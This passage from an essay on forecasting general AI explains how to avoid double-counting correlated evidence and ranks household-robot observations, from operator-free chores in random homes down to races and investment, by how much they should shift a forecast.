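Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. If one company reaches a thousand homes and that doubles the odds, the forecast rises to 33%. When a second company with similar models, operators and training methods does the same, its success was fairly predictable from the first, so the forecast should rise less. With a likelihood ratio of 1.1 for the second announcement, it rises to about 35%, whereas doubling the odds again would give 50%.

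### Which observations should count most

This ranking is a judgement. It orders observations by how much they should change a forecast of general AI in the cognitive sense, from most to least.

1. A general-purpose model that nobody built for robots does unannounced chores in randomly chosen homes, with no operator, about as well as a person steering the same robot. A narrow solution could hardly produce this result, and the model would bring one set of abilities to both desk work and housework.
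2. Robots get better at a whole family of chores that their developers left out of the training data, as the rest of the data grows. This would suggest that physical skills can spread to new tasks as language skills did.
3. Developers collect ten times as much data, people can do the chores by steering the same robots, and the software still fails at anything new. This should lower the forecast, because it would rule out the two easiest excuses.
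4. Published figures show interventions on first visits falling steeply over several versions of the software. This would be real progress, but practice in a great many similar homes could explain it.
5. Robots clean thousands of homes with an undisclosed number of operators.
6. A company films a robot doing a chore for the first time. Most such videos should barely change a forecast, unless the chore seemed to need an ability that robots lack.
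7. Robots win races, dance, or attract more money.

Sport belongs near the bottom because, as Queensland University of Technology robotics professor Jonathan Roberts explains, a sporting display can show what a robot does when everything goes right, while competitions based on everyday tasks can expose what happens when things go wrong. Investment belongs there too, because investors may be wrong. State of AI had predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off, but it rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025. The publication's doubts about putting the robots to use may still prove justified, as it acknowledges.

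Someone forecasting Metaculus's general question would need a different order. One genuine video of a robot assembling the model Ferrari by itself could meet the physical requirement, even if the robot had failed its first nine attempts. The same system would also have to meet the question's other requirements.
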